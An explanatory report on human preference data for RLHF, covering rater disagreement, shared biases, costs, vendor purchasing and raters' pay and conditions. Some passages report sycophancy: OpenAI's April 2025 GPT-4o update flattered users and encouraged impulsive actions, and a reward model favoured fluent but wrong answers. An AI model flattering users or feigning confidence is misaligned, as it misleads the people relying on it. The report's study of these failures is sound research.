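Paying for more raters brings a majority vote closer to the correct answer when disagreement comes from random errors, but it hides the minority's preference when users want different things. If 60% of users prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, a single rater chooses the short answer 60% of the time, a majority of three does so 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends this concern to experts and treats their disagreements as something to study rather than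 remove.

Keeping every label is not enough to capture disagreement, because an ordinary reward model gives each response a single score. If half the raters prefer response A and the other half prefer response B, the two scores should come out equal, just as they would if no rater had a preference. In practice, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one response about as strongly on divided pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. When they used the gap between scores to identify the divided pairs, they did slightly worse than guessing.

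They then trained a reward model that gives each response a mean score $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which measures how much raters differ about it. The difference between the scores of A and B has mean $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and variance

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B,$$

where $\rho$ reflects how similarly raters see the two responses. A difference near zero stands for a tie, a larger one for a slight preference and a still larger one for a strong preference. On MultiPref, this model predicted individual raters' choices as well as the ordinary kind (66% in both cases). Given one divided pair and one agreed pair, it would identify the divided one about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary model. That is a modest ability, but a developer needs several raters per pair only for the training data and can then screen other pairs automatically.

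### Whose preferences the data record

If people differ in taste, a preference dataset depends on who ranks the outputs. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by dividing InstructGPT's raters into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the group left out. The small gap is reassuring, but all the raters worked for the same company under the same instructions.

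Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited a more varied group of 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, and recorded their backgrounds and values. Participants chose their own topics, saw up to four responses from a pool of 21 models, and scored each with a slider. They had no instructions about what made a response good. The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. One version of Meta's Llama ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall.

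In PRISM's US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when shown with three others. The researchers simulated letting small groups choose one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, the average American did about as well as with a representative group, or better, but non-white Americans did worse. PRISM probably overstates disagreement about everyday requests, because the researchers asked participants to raise controversial subjects and matters of personal values. It also covers only English speakers.

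Raters can express a preference only among the responses they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious rater's choice among them won't show that the rater would have preferred a religious one.

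Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using responses written to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. But nearly all of the 21 language models given the same prompts in English leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and the models matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four responses from one model included none that leaned toward tradition or put security first.

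Prompting a model to write four responses at once that represented diverse values raised the share of response sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%. The researchers then tried to train models toward each set of values, using an AI judge to label the comparisons. Fine-tuning on ordinary responses barely changed the models, but those fine-tuned on the diverse responses beat the original models about 70–90% of the time.

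The team used this method to build Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can study directly how people disagree. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has one rater per prompt and doesn't record who made each choice.

### Biases that raters share

Averaging doesn't remove errors that raters share. Suppose a shorter response is better by 0.4 on the reward scale, but raters' shared preference for length adds 0.6 to the longer one. The longer response then leads by 0.2 and wins 55% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. Collecting a million more comparisons would only make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order. High agreement doesn't rule out this bias, since raters who always chose the longer response would agree perfectly.

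Length and formatting are the easiest of these biases to measure. Kirk and colleagues told the models in PRISM to use no more than 50 words, so that length would not dominate the scores. Longer responses still scored higher, as did those with numbered points or a closing question. Line breaks, refusals and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered scores. Together these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Their influence on a trained model could be larger, because a model can add a few words or a closing question to almost every response. Length is also the most common cause of disagreement in the table above, so an average preference for longer answers can hide many people who want shorter ones.

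The order in which raters see the responses seems to matter little when developers manage the raters closely. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so raters favoured neither position on average. But the company supplying the raters may have affected the rankings. Scale AI's raters mostly marked one response as clearly better, while Translated's raters, who handled the languages other than English, hedged more often. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause was either a difference in training or easier prompts.

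Lambert adds prefix bias, in which the opening words of a response influence the choice too much, and sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth. Developers find sycophancy harder to detect and correct than excess length and formatting, because raters themselves like it and the instructions may not mention it.

A confident tone can also win over raters who don't check the facts. Anthropic told its crowd workers that "lying isn't helpful". Bai and colleagues report that the workers still often preferred responses with links that didn't work, though they could have checked by clicking.

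The reward models trained on these choices had a similar weakness. In one test, a user asked how US presidential elections work. One response admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search. The other gave a fluent explanation but wrongly said there are 270 electors. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win. The reward model strongly preferred the second response. The model was confidently wrong in three cases, including this one, and each time it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. People wrote these responses, so they may have differed from anything in the training data. The model still chose correctly in 86% of the test overall.

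### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because it flattered users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

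OpenAI had meant to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its later post, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, described a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the update's changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

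Thumbs-up ratings come from users, who may enjoy being agreed with, rather than from paid raters with instructions. OpenAI's update also included other changes, so the company's account does not show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data alone.

OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem before release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers said the model seemed slightly "off", though their instructions covered tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, and it went ahead because the results were favourable. Like the thumbs data, those tests relied on users' immediate reactions, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please people in the moment.

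## What human comparisons cost

A human comparison costs a developer about $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, according to Lambert. A leading language model can make the same choice for less than a cent. Human comparisons cost so much more because a person has to read the prompt and both responses, and may have to check facts. Buyers often want several people to read each pair, and some of the comparisons they pay for are unusable.

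### The parts of the price

Suppose a comparison takes 5 minutes and a rater costs $30 an hour. One judgment then costs $2.50. With three raters per pair the price is $7.50, and 100,000 pairs come to $750,000. These numbers are only an illustration, and they cover nothing but the raters' time. Someone also has to check the work, the buyer may discard some of the comparisons, and a vendor that supplies the raters adds its margin. The full price of one usable comparison is

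$$C = \frac{n \times \frac{t}{60} \times w \times (1 + q) \times (1 + m)}{f}$$

Here $n$ raters each spend $t$ minutes at $w$ dollars an hour, checking adds a share $q$ to the labour cost, the vendor adds a markup $m$, and the buyer keeps a fraction $f$ of the comparisons. If, again as an illustration, checking adds 10%, the vendor adds 30% and the buyer keeps 80%, the $7.50 becomes about $13.40 per usable comparison, or $1.34 million for 100,000.

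Discards alone can noticeably raise the cost of human comparisons. NVIDIA could train on only 78% of its HelpSteer2-Preference pairs, so each usable pair cost about 28% more than each pair collected.

Checking raters' work also takes time. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) describes how OpenAI managed 56 contractors for a model that answered questions by searching the web. Each contractor first completed a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The researchers also judged about 100 pairs themselves and gave the same pairs to all the raters to measure how often the judgements agreed. At ten minutes per comparison, 56 people would need more than 900 hours in total for those pairs, compared with about 3,600 hours for the whole dataset of 21,548 comparisons.

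The cost of labelling a pair rises in proportion to the number of people who judge it. *HPSv3* (2025), a project on generated images, had 9 to 19 people judge each pair in part of its dataset, then trained only on pairs with a confidence level above 95%. At $30 an hour, even 15 seconds per judgement would cost between $1.13 and $2.38 per pair, before accounting for discarded pairs.

Paying several raters to judge each pair is often poor value when training a reward model. At $2.50 per judgment and 73% agreement between raters, a bit of information costs about $7 from single raters and about $12 from majority votes of three. A developer may still have good reason to pay the higher price for a reliable test set or to learn where people disagree.

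Longer rankings give more information per minute of reading. Suppose the prompt takes one minute to read and each response takes two. A rater then needs 5 minutes for a pair, which costs $2.50, and 19 minutes for nine responses, which costs $9.50. Ranking nine responses gives 36 comparisons at about 26 cents each, but the comparisons overlap, so the ranking holds at most 18.5 bits of information. If the rater makes no errors, that is about 51 cents per bit, compared with $2.50 for a single pair. The calculation leaves out the time the rater spends sorting, and nine long responses may be hard to keep in mind.

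### How long people take

Published times per comparison range from a few seconds to an hour or more, which is how long experts spent on each one for GDPval. Much of the variation comes from how much annotators have to read, and some from what else the developer asks them to do.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 people on 2,100 tasks in each of its datasets. A judgment alone took just under a minute. When the same people went back and explained their reasoning aloud, the total rose to about six minutes. The shorter time excludes pauses of more than 30 seconds, which hourly wages would probably still cover.

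*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) found that extra detail added much less time. Raters took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query. When they also marked particular passages, such as the ones they disliked, they took 455 seconds, or 9% longer. The two results are compatible. Raters who study two long texts are already working out their reasons, so recording them along the way adds little time. Writing a separate explanation afterwards takes longer because they have to go through the material again. The marked passages can also be turned into additional training pairs, which lowers the cost of each pair.

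WebGPT's raters needed about ten minutes per comparison because they had to read the sources that each answer quoted and judge whether these supported its claims. OpenAI did not ask them to do their own research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective. For most of the project, the detailed ratings were required in only a tenth of the tasks. The team trained only on the final choice, because adding some of the other ratings did not significantly improve the reward model. The extra questions may still have made raters read more carefully.

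Software can do some of the raters' work. For *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI judges on very long videos, a language model found the moments in the video relevant to each question, and the rating interface underlined the differences between the two answers. Raters still took a median of 7 to 11 minutes. Using a model to find the moments also makes the human label depend partly on that model, because raters may never see a relevant moment it missed.

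### Published prices

Few projects publish what they paid. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained a series of reward models, estimates $0.10 to $0.70 for each human-labelled pair. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the project's authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That is roughly 78,000 to 117,000 labels, at a total cost of between $8,000 and $82,000. The longest comparisons took 5 minutes. If those cost $0.70 each, the annotators' time cost $8.40 an hour, which helps explain why the price is so far below the $2.50 in the example above.

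In 2023, Google Cloud's labelling service charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, or about 11 cents a unit. A Reddit post and two summaries of it together averaged 304 words, so one comparison cost about $0.67. At the same rate, comparing two detailed responses to a long conversation, 1,500 words in all, would cost about $3.30. Neither estimate includes the cost of training raters or hiring experts.

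| Year | What people compared | Time per judgment | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Answers with web sources (Nakano and colleagues) | About 10 minutes | Hourly pay, rate not published |
| 2023 | Summaries of Reddit posts | Not measured | $0.67 at Google Cloud's list price |
| 2025 | Pairs for a reward model (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10–$0.70 |
| 2025 | Long responses to difficult queries (*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*) | About 7 minutes | Not published |
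| 2026 | Chat responses (*PERSONAJUDGE*) | Under 1 minute, or 6 with reasons | Not published |
| 2026 | Answers about long videos (*PlaylistEval*) | 7 to 11 minutes | About $0.96–$1.51 in pay |
| 2026 | Preference data in general (Lambert) | Not given | About $1 or more, sometimes over $10 per prompt |

These prices don't all measure the same thing. The PlaylistEval figure is only the pay for one rater's time, calculated from an average of $8.23 an hour. Three people judged each pair, so the pay per pair was roughly $3 to $4.50. A price per prompt may cover several comparisons if the prompt starts a longer conversation.

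It is unclear whether human comparisons are getting more expensive. Lambert writes that the cost of human labour stays roughly constant while AI feedback gets better and cheaper. But *Futures of the data foundry business model*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, argues that human preference data is becoming more expensive because buyers want specialists and vendors have to hire more people in the United States and other Western countries. Both claims can be true if the price of an easy comparison holds steady while buyers move to harder ones.

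### How a purchase runs

Many developers buy comparisons from vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which recruit the raters and manage their work. Lambert describes the process partly from experience at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. The buyer first has to find a vendor with capacity. Vendors can organise only a limited number of qualified people, and they favour customers with large budgets or famous names. They often discount the first batches to attract repeat business. Buyers have to book mathematics and code work weeks ahead, and those who would rather wait for a better model can't always postpone, because the vendor has already scheduled its raters' next job.

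The buyer and vendor then agree on detailed instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases. The first deliveries are for calibration. Lambert explained on the podcast Latent Space that the buyer reads samples from each batch and asks for changes, and the vendor sends more data as the two sides come to agree on what they want. Each extra question put to raters slows the task and raises the price. Meta, for example, had raters record which response was better and also whether the responses were safe.

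In Lambert's example, a small contract costs about $500,000 for six weekly batches. At $1 to $10 per comparison, that buys between 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert expects a buyer to throw out much of the first batches. If a buyer discarded two of six equal batches, each remaining comparison would effectively cost 50% more than the contract price. The actual increase is probably smaller, since early batches tend to be smaller.

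Preference data can also fail to improve a model even when the supplier fulfils the contract. According to Interconnects, Hugging Face's first purchase of preference data brought no meaningful gains on the team's tests, and the team wasn't ready to make full use of the data. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on comparisons that never reach a final model, and regards this as a normal cost of the business.

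Buyers also face problems and expenses that the price per comparison doesn't include. Some vendors have delivered the data only after customers threatened legal or financial action. Standard contract terms often stop the buyer from publishing what it makes with the data. It is increasingly hard to be sure that raters haven't used a language model, and if they have, the buyer is paying the human price for AI labels. The buyer also needs its own staff. In 2023, Interconnects' *Llama 2* gave a guess of at least six to ten people for effective RLHF on Meta's scale, partly because working with outside vendors takes so much time.

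Developers can avoid the vendor's margin and gain more control by employing raters directly, but they then have to recruit and manage the raters and keep them busy between projects. Google had already begun to employ raters directly when Lambert wrote about the industry's future.

### From one comparison to a whole dataset

HelpSteer3-Preference used three to five raters per pair, for a total of between about 121,000 and 202,000 judgments. At the illustrative $2.50 per judgment, the raters' time would cost about $300,000 to $500,000. WebGPT's 3,600 hours would cost $108,000 at the same rate of $30 an hour. Neither project has published its actual costs.

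Meta bought more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, released in 2023, when similar open datasets barely reached 100,000. Meta did not publish the cost, so the figures in circulation are Lambert's estimates. He said on the Latent Space podcast that he had taken the price of a small pilot contract at Hugging Face and scaled it up to Meta's volume.

Lambert first estimated that Meta's human comparisons for Llama 2 cost $20 million to $25 million. The estimate was too high because he had applied a price per prompt to each comparison, although Meta's conversations had about four turns per prompt. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* corrected the figure to about $8 million, and its *Alignment-as-a-service* later gave a range of $6 million to $10 million. Meta collected more than a million comparisons, so even $10 million works out to less than $10 each.

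Lambert estimated that the whole Llama 2 project cost $20 million to $45 million. If the preference data cost $8 million, it was 18% to 40% of the total. Both cost estimates come from an outsider, and the size of the correction shows how much misunderstanding the unit of sale can change the result.

### What the industry spends

Estimates for the whole industry usually start from vendors' revenue. Scale AI's annualized revenue was about $250 million in early 2022 and $750 million in late 2023, according to Forbes figures quoted by Interconnects. In 2024, Scale took in about $870 million and Surge AI about $1.2 billion. *A Stargate for Data*, a blog post by willdepue, puts total spending across vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding AI companies' in-house work, and forecasts more than $100 billion a year by 2030. The post gives no source for the $7 billion, and the forecast requires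 spending to grow about fourteenfold.

These totals cover far more than rankings. Vendors also sell written examples, test questions, difficult tasks written by experts, and software environments in which models practise, and Scale has military customers too. No public source reports spending on rankings separately, and their share has probably changed. Around the time of Llama 3.1, in 2024, Thomas Scialom, who led post-training on Meta's models, said he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences and RLHF instead of written instructions. According to willdepue, the market has since moved toward specialised expert work.

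Arena's revenue comes mainly from human comparisons. Lambert reports that in 2026 the company reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within roughly eight months of starting to sell A/B tests to businesses. But Arena sells evaluations of finished models, so this figure doesn't measure spending on training data.

### Does human data cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that companies spent about 3.1 times as much on human data as on the compute for training leading models in 2024. They compared the combined revenues of major labelling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, with the combined reported compute costs of training top models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They conclude that high-quality human data is the main marginal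 cost of training such models and will hold back progress if the trends continue.

The two sides of this comparison differ in scope. The compute side counts only final training runs and, as Zhu and Kang state in their footnotes, leaves out earlier research and the cost of building data centres. The data side counts a whole year of vendors' sales, including data for experiments, evaluations and unreleased models, and sales to customers outside the group of leading developers. It also leaves out raters whom AI companies employ directly, which lowers the estimate. The ratio therefore can't show that a typical AI company spends more on human data than on all its compute.

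Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They attribute most of the growth in labelling costs to Mercor, whose annual recurring revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million, and they don't expect such growth to last. The factor of 88 can't describe the industry's total spending, because Scale alone was already earning at a rate of $250 million a year in early 2022. Multiplying that by 88 gives $22 billion, about three times willdepue's more recent figure for all vendors.

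Zhu and Kang's two case studies assume a price of $100 per item. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 samples in reinforcement learning and about $500,000 of compute. At $100 each, having people label the samples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used 600 samples and $360 of compute, a ratio of 167. Zhu and Kang correctly point out that the data would still cost more than the compute at $10 per item. For MiniMax-M1, though, the data would cost less than the compute if the price were below about $3.60 per item, which is within the range for ordinary comparisons. The $14 million is also hypothetical, since it assumes that people labelled everything and that none of the data came from another model.

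The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, however, estimates that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company's spending on experts who label or create individual items stayed at about $100 million a year. He argues that companies spend much more on researchers and on compute for experiments, both of which Zhu and Kang leave out. He also counts developing better ways to make data as research rather than as buying data.

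Greenblatt's view of spending is therefore compatible with Zhu and Kang's, since human data can cost more than the final training run and still be a small part of a company's budget. They disagree more directly about whether a shortage of human data would hold AI back. Greenblatt argues that most labelling needs decent judgment more than expertise beyond the model's own, and that AI is especially good at speeding up data production. His figure of 25% is a personal judgment, not derived from a company's accounts.

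Willdepue credits OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity largely to focused data collection, including custom tasks and dedicated research teams. Greenblatt observes that Anthropic doesn't seem to be hiring large numbers of mathematicians or security experts to label data, yet its models keep improving in both fields. They disagree partly because willdepue counts the research teams as part of data collection, while Greenblatt would count them as research. Outsiders can't settle the rest of the disagreement without knowing how much of the training material came from people and how much from models, which neither company publishes.

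## The people who rank model outputs

OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's replies, in an effort known internally as Project Lily. Cox (2026) reported on the work in *Inside 'Project Lily'* for the news site 404 Media, after seeing instruction guides, the contractors' chat channels, the rating system and some of the prompts.

Contractors pick a task from a dashboard and read a user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation around it. They summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several responses from ChatGPT. Le Fil IA's *OpenAI emploie des centaines de prestataires qui lisent vos conversations avec ChatGPT* (2026), an AI-written summary of the press coverage, gives the scale as one to seven, as in InstructGPT's rating tool. Such scores also imply comparisons, since a response rated 6 was judged better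 than one rated 4.

The summary step probably makes the ratings more useful, because when two contractors score the same replies differently, their summaries can show whether they understood the request the same way. Ambiguous prompts caused the disagreement in about a fifth of the disputed pairs that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined.

One aim of the project is to reduce flattery in ChatGPT's replies. Contractors can judge this better than users because they didn't write the prompts, so they have less reason to enjoy a reply that agrees with the user. OpenAI trained its overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 partly on users' thumbs-up ratings.

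### What contractors see of the users

The dashboard hides usernames, but above some prompts it shows contractors a "user memories summary" of what the person has used ChatGPT for before, which can include where in the world they live. The summary helps a contractor judge whether a reply suits the user, but also makes the user easier to identify. In some of the prompts Cox saw, users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private.

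OpenAI told 404 Media that it first runs conversations through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. On its page about the model, OpenAI says the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when context is limited. Contractors have instructions to escalate any task that still contains personal information, but they will already have seen that information.

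404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer before publication and later pointed to a help page. The setting that permits the review is on by default, according to Le Fil IA. Anthropic also has people review chats, but it says it does so only for users who have switched the setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats.

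Constantin argues that hiding usernames does not settle the matter in Europe. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation must inform people when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient cannot identify them. The case was not about ChatGPT, and the court did not decide whether a help page is enough notice.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Project Lily*, considers the programme new in its size and its use of real chats, but Meta was already using real chats a year earlier. Shibu (2025), in *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*, describes contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot and reported seeing phone numbers, email addresses and photographs that users had sent.

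### From laboratory to contractor

Most people who rank model outputs get their tasks and pay from a vendor, not directly from the company whose model they judge. Some of OpenAI's contractors work through Mercor. Google hires AI raters through several outside firms, including Accenture and formerly Appen, according to a Guardian report quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Scale AI runs the Outlier platform, whose clients include Meta, OpenAI and Google.

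The fullest account of work at Mercor comes from the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers for The Verge and New York Magazine in March 2026. 凤凰网 published a Chinese version of the feature, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Mercor's founders started the company in 2023 to match engineers abroad with technology firms, using interviews conducted by AI. The company changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals to produce training data.

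Vendors tell contractors very little. Projects have code names, and managers refer to the AI company only as "the client". Contractors who work out who the client is aren't allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues. Dzieza found that some were so afraid of breaking these rules that they replaced the code names with their own on public forums, where a project named Raven became "Poe". Because of the secrecy, contractors often don't know what their ratings are for, and outsiders usually can't connect a complaint about working conditions to a particular model.

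Nobody has published a count of the people who rank outputs. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers. Mercor told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Both figures include people who do other kinds of data work, such as recording speech or marking when speakers in an audio clip start and stop.

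### From crowd workers to specialists

Early projects needed people who could read two summaries and pick the better one. As models improved, developers wanted people who could tell whether an answer about chemistry or tax law was right. In March 2026, Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* described Project Stagecraft, in which people from fields such as farming and commercial aviation wrote tasks that reflected their real work. According to Briefly's summary of the story, the project had about 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers, paid $50 an hour or more.

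Many specialists now write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring a response, instead of choosing between responses. According to Dzieza, this changed because chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding intelligent but were not reliable enough for professional work. Programming was an exception, because software can check whether code runs. There is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write rubrics. A language model can then use a rubric to score any number of responses.

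This has split the rater's old job into several. One contractor writes a rubric and another grades it. Others use rubrics to judge responses, or write the ideal response that meets every criterion. When a laboratory wants only problems that its model can't yet solve, contractors also have to invent a request that makes the model fail. In some far more elaborate projects, teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers play the staff of an imaginary company and produce a hundred or more files for it, which a second team uses to build difficult tasks. One worker recalled spending 16-hour days on such files.

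Contractors also still rate model outputs. One, whom Dzieza calls Katya, had left journalism for marketing, where AI had taken over much of the work. On her first Mercor project, she wrote example requests, ideal answers and rubrics. On her second, she judged conversations between a chatbot and people who seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam, checking whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone.

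Many of the people in these accounts have lost work to AI or expect to. Katie Williams, a video editor, spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor. "I joked with my friends I'm training AI to take my job someday," she told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Futurism.

### What the work pays

Advertised pay varies enormously. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed 3,988 open roles with an hourly rate. For roles open to US residents, in the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. The widest gap was in law, medicine and finance, where the median was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The job board also breaks rates down by professional field:

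| Field | Lowest median rate | Highest median rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) |

Roles within one field can differ a great deal. Medicine includes both nurses and surgeons, and platforms that recruit in different countries offer different rates. The site collects its figures from the platforms' public job pages, so they are advertised rates, and a $180 role may provide only a few hours of work or end after two days.

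A rough estimate for Mercor suggests how far average earnings can fall below full-time pay at the hourly rate. Moneywise, citing Bloomberg, reports that Mercor pays its contractors more than $2 million a day. Divided among the 30,000 people active each week, that is about $470 per person per week, or a little over nine hours of work at $50 an hour. The payment and headcount figures come from different reports and may not describe the same period. The average also combines people who work a few hours beside another job with people who depend on the income.

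Surveys of workers show lower hourly pay than the advertisements do. The Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer.

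The union and TechEquity both campaign for better conditions, and 160 respondents can't represent a workforce of hundreds of thousands. The survey also included people who do work other than ranking, such as rating the quality of search results. The gap between its $15 and the job board's $180 probably reflects different groups of workers as well as the difference between offered and actual pay.

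Pay outside rich countries can be much lower. An AFP report, published in Dawn as *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), quotes a Venezuelan in Colombia who earned 5 to 25 US cents per task on five platforms. AFP also reports that Remotasks, a Scale AI subsidiary, paid about one cent for tasks that could take hours. Outlier, another Scale subsidiary, advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology. Scale says its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates.

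### Waiting, unpaid hours and cancelled projects

Contractors often wait for tasks to appear, and most are not paid for that time. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66% of respondents waited at their computers for at least three hours a week and 26% for more than eight. Only 30% received pay when no tasks were available. A contractor with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour.

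Katya's projects show how irregular the work can be. She was saving for the deposit on a flat when Mercor suspended her first project, two days after she started, and cancelled it a few days later. She was offered the second on a Sunday, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and the contractors rushed to finish as many as they could before the tasks ran out. A later project resembled the first but was harder and paid $8 an hour less. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes a worker in Dzieza's feature who asked how long the evening's tasks would last, wanting to know "whether I can sleep or not".

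Almost every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that as a project went on, demands grew, they had less time and pay fell. AI Productivity reports that Mercor also cut pay when it moved people from Musen, a project with about 5,000 workers, to a new one. Mercor's reasons were that the new project had a steadier supply of tasks and let people work more hours. A worker whose hourly rate falls by 20% has to work 25% more hours to earn the same weekly income.

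Time limits can also lead to unpaid work. Mercor contractors run Insightful, a program that records their computer activity, and Mercor may deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris switched Insightful off while reading instructions to look faster. When he ran over the limit, he switched it off again and finished the task without pay. He had seen colleagues mention in the chat that a task had taken too long and then disappear from the project the next day.

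If many people do this, the vendor's records understate how long careful work takes, and managers may conclude that the time limit is generous. One retail specialist's limit per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. At an illustrative $50 an hour, a task that still took eight hours would then pay $175, or about $22 per hour worked.

The companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and to catch people who use AI. Some monitoring is hard to avoid if clients are paying by the hour for human judgment. But short time limits reward speed, and over half of the surveyed US workers who had an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also found that 87% regularly received tasks they had not had enough training for. These are workers' opinions, and the survey did not measure the quality of their labels.

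### The Kenyan workers in TIME's investigation

Articles about the people who rank chatbot answers often cite a TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023). It reported that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, to make ChatGPT less toxic. Payslips seen by TIME showed take-home wages of about $1.32 to $2 an hour.

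These workers labelled toxic text rather than ranking chatbot answers. They read passages, some with graphic descriptions of sexual abuse, and marked what kind of harmful material each contained, so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognise it. A reward model is trained instead on which of two replies people prefer, and InstructGPT had its own team of contractors to rank outputs. The $2 wage was therefore for a different part of the work behind ChatGPT and doesn't show what people earned for ranking.

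The case does show how it can become unclear whether a laboratory or its vendor is responsible for workers. Workers said they had targets for accuracy and speed, with bonuses for meeting them. According to LADbible, OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. Sama said it had offered counselling, and it ended the contract ahead of schedule in 2022.

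People who work with chatbots can also encounter disturbing material. In US lawsuits against Scale AI, workers said they had to talk to a chatbot about how to poison or murder someone. Scale told AFP that it warns people about such topics in advance, lets them stop at any time, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline.

### Disputes over status and surveillance

Some of those lawsuits also accuse Scale of failing to pay workers and of wrongly treating them as independent contractors. Scale declined to discuss the cases with AFP in October 2025. Mercor faces a similar accusation of a "scheme to misclassify workers", as quoted by Moneywise.

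Unlike independent contractors, US employees generally have a right to a minimum wage and overtime pay. A company that hires contractors is not supposed to control when and how they work. Dzieza's feature describes software that times people to the second and managers who threaten to remove slow workers. Both look like control, and could support a claim that the workers are employees. But the feature also describes contractors who can often choose their tasks and hours, which could support the company's side. Respondents to the union's survey valued that flexibility.

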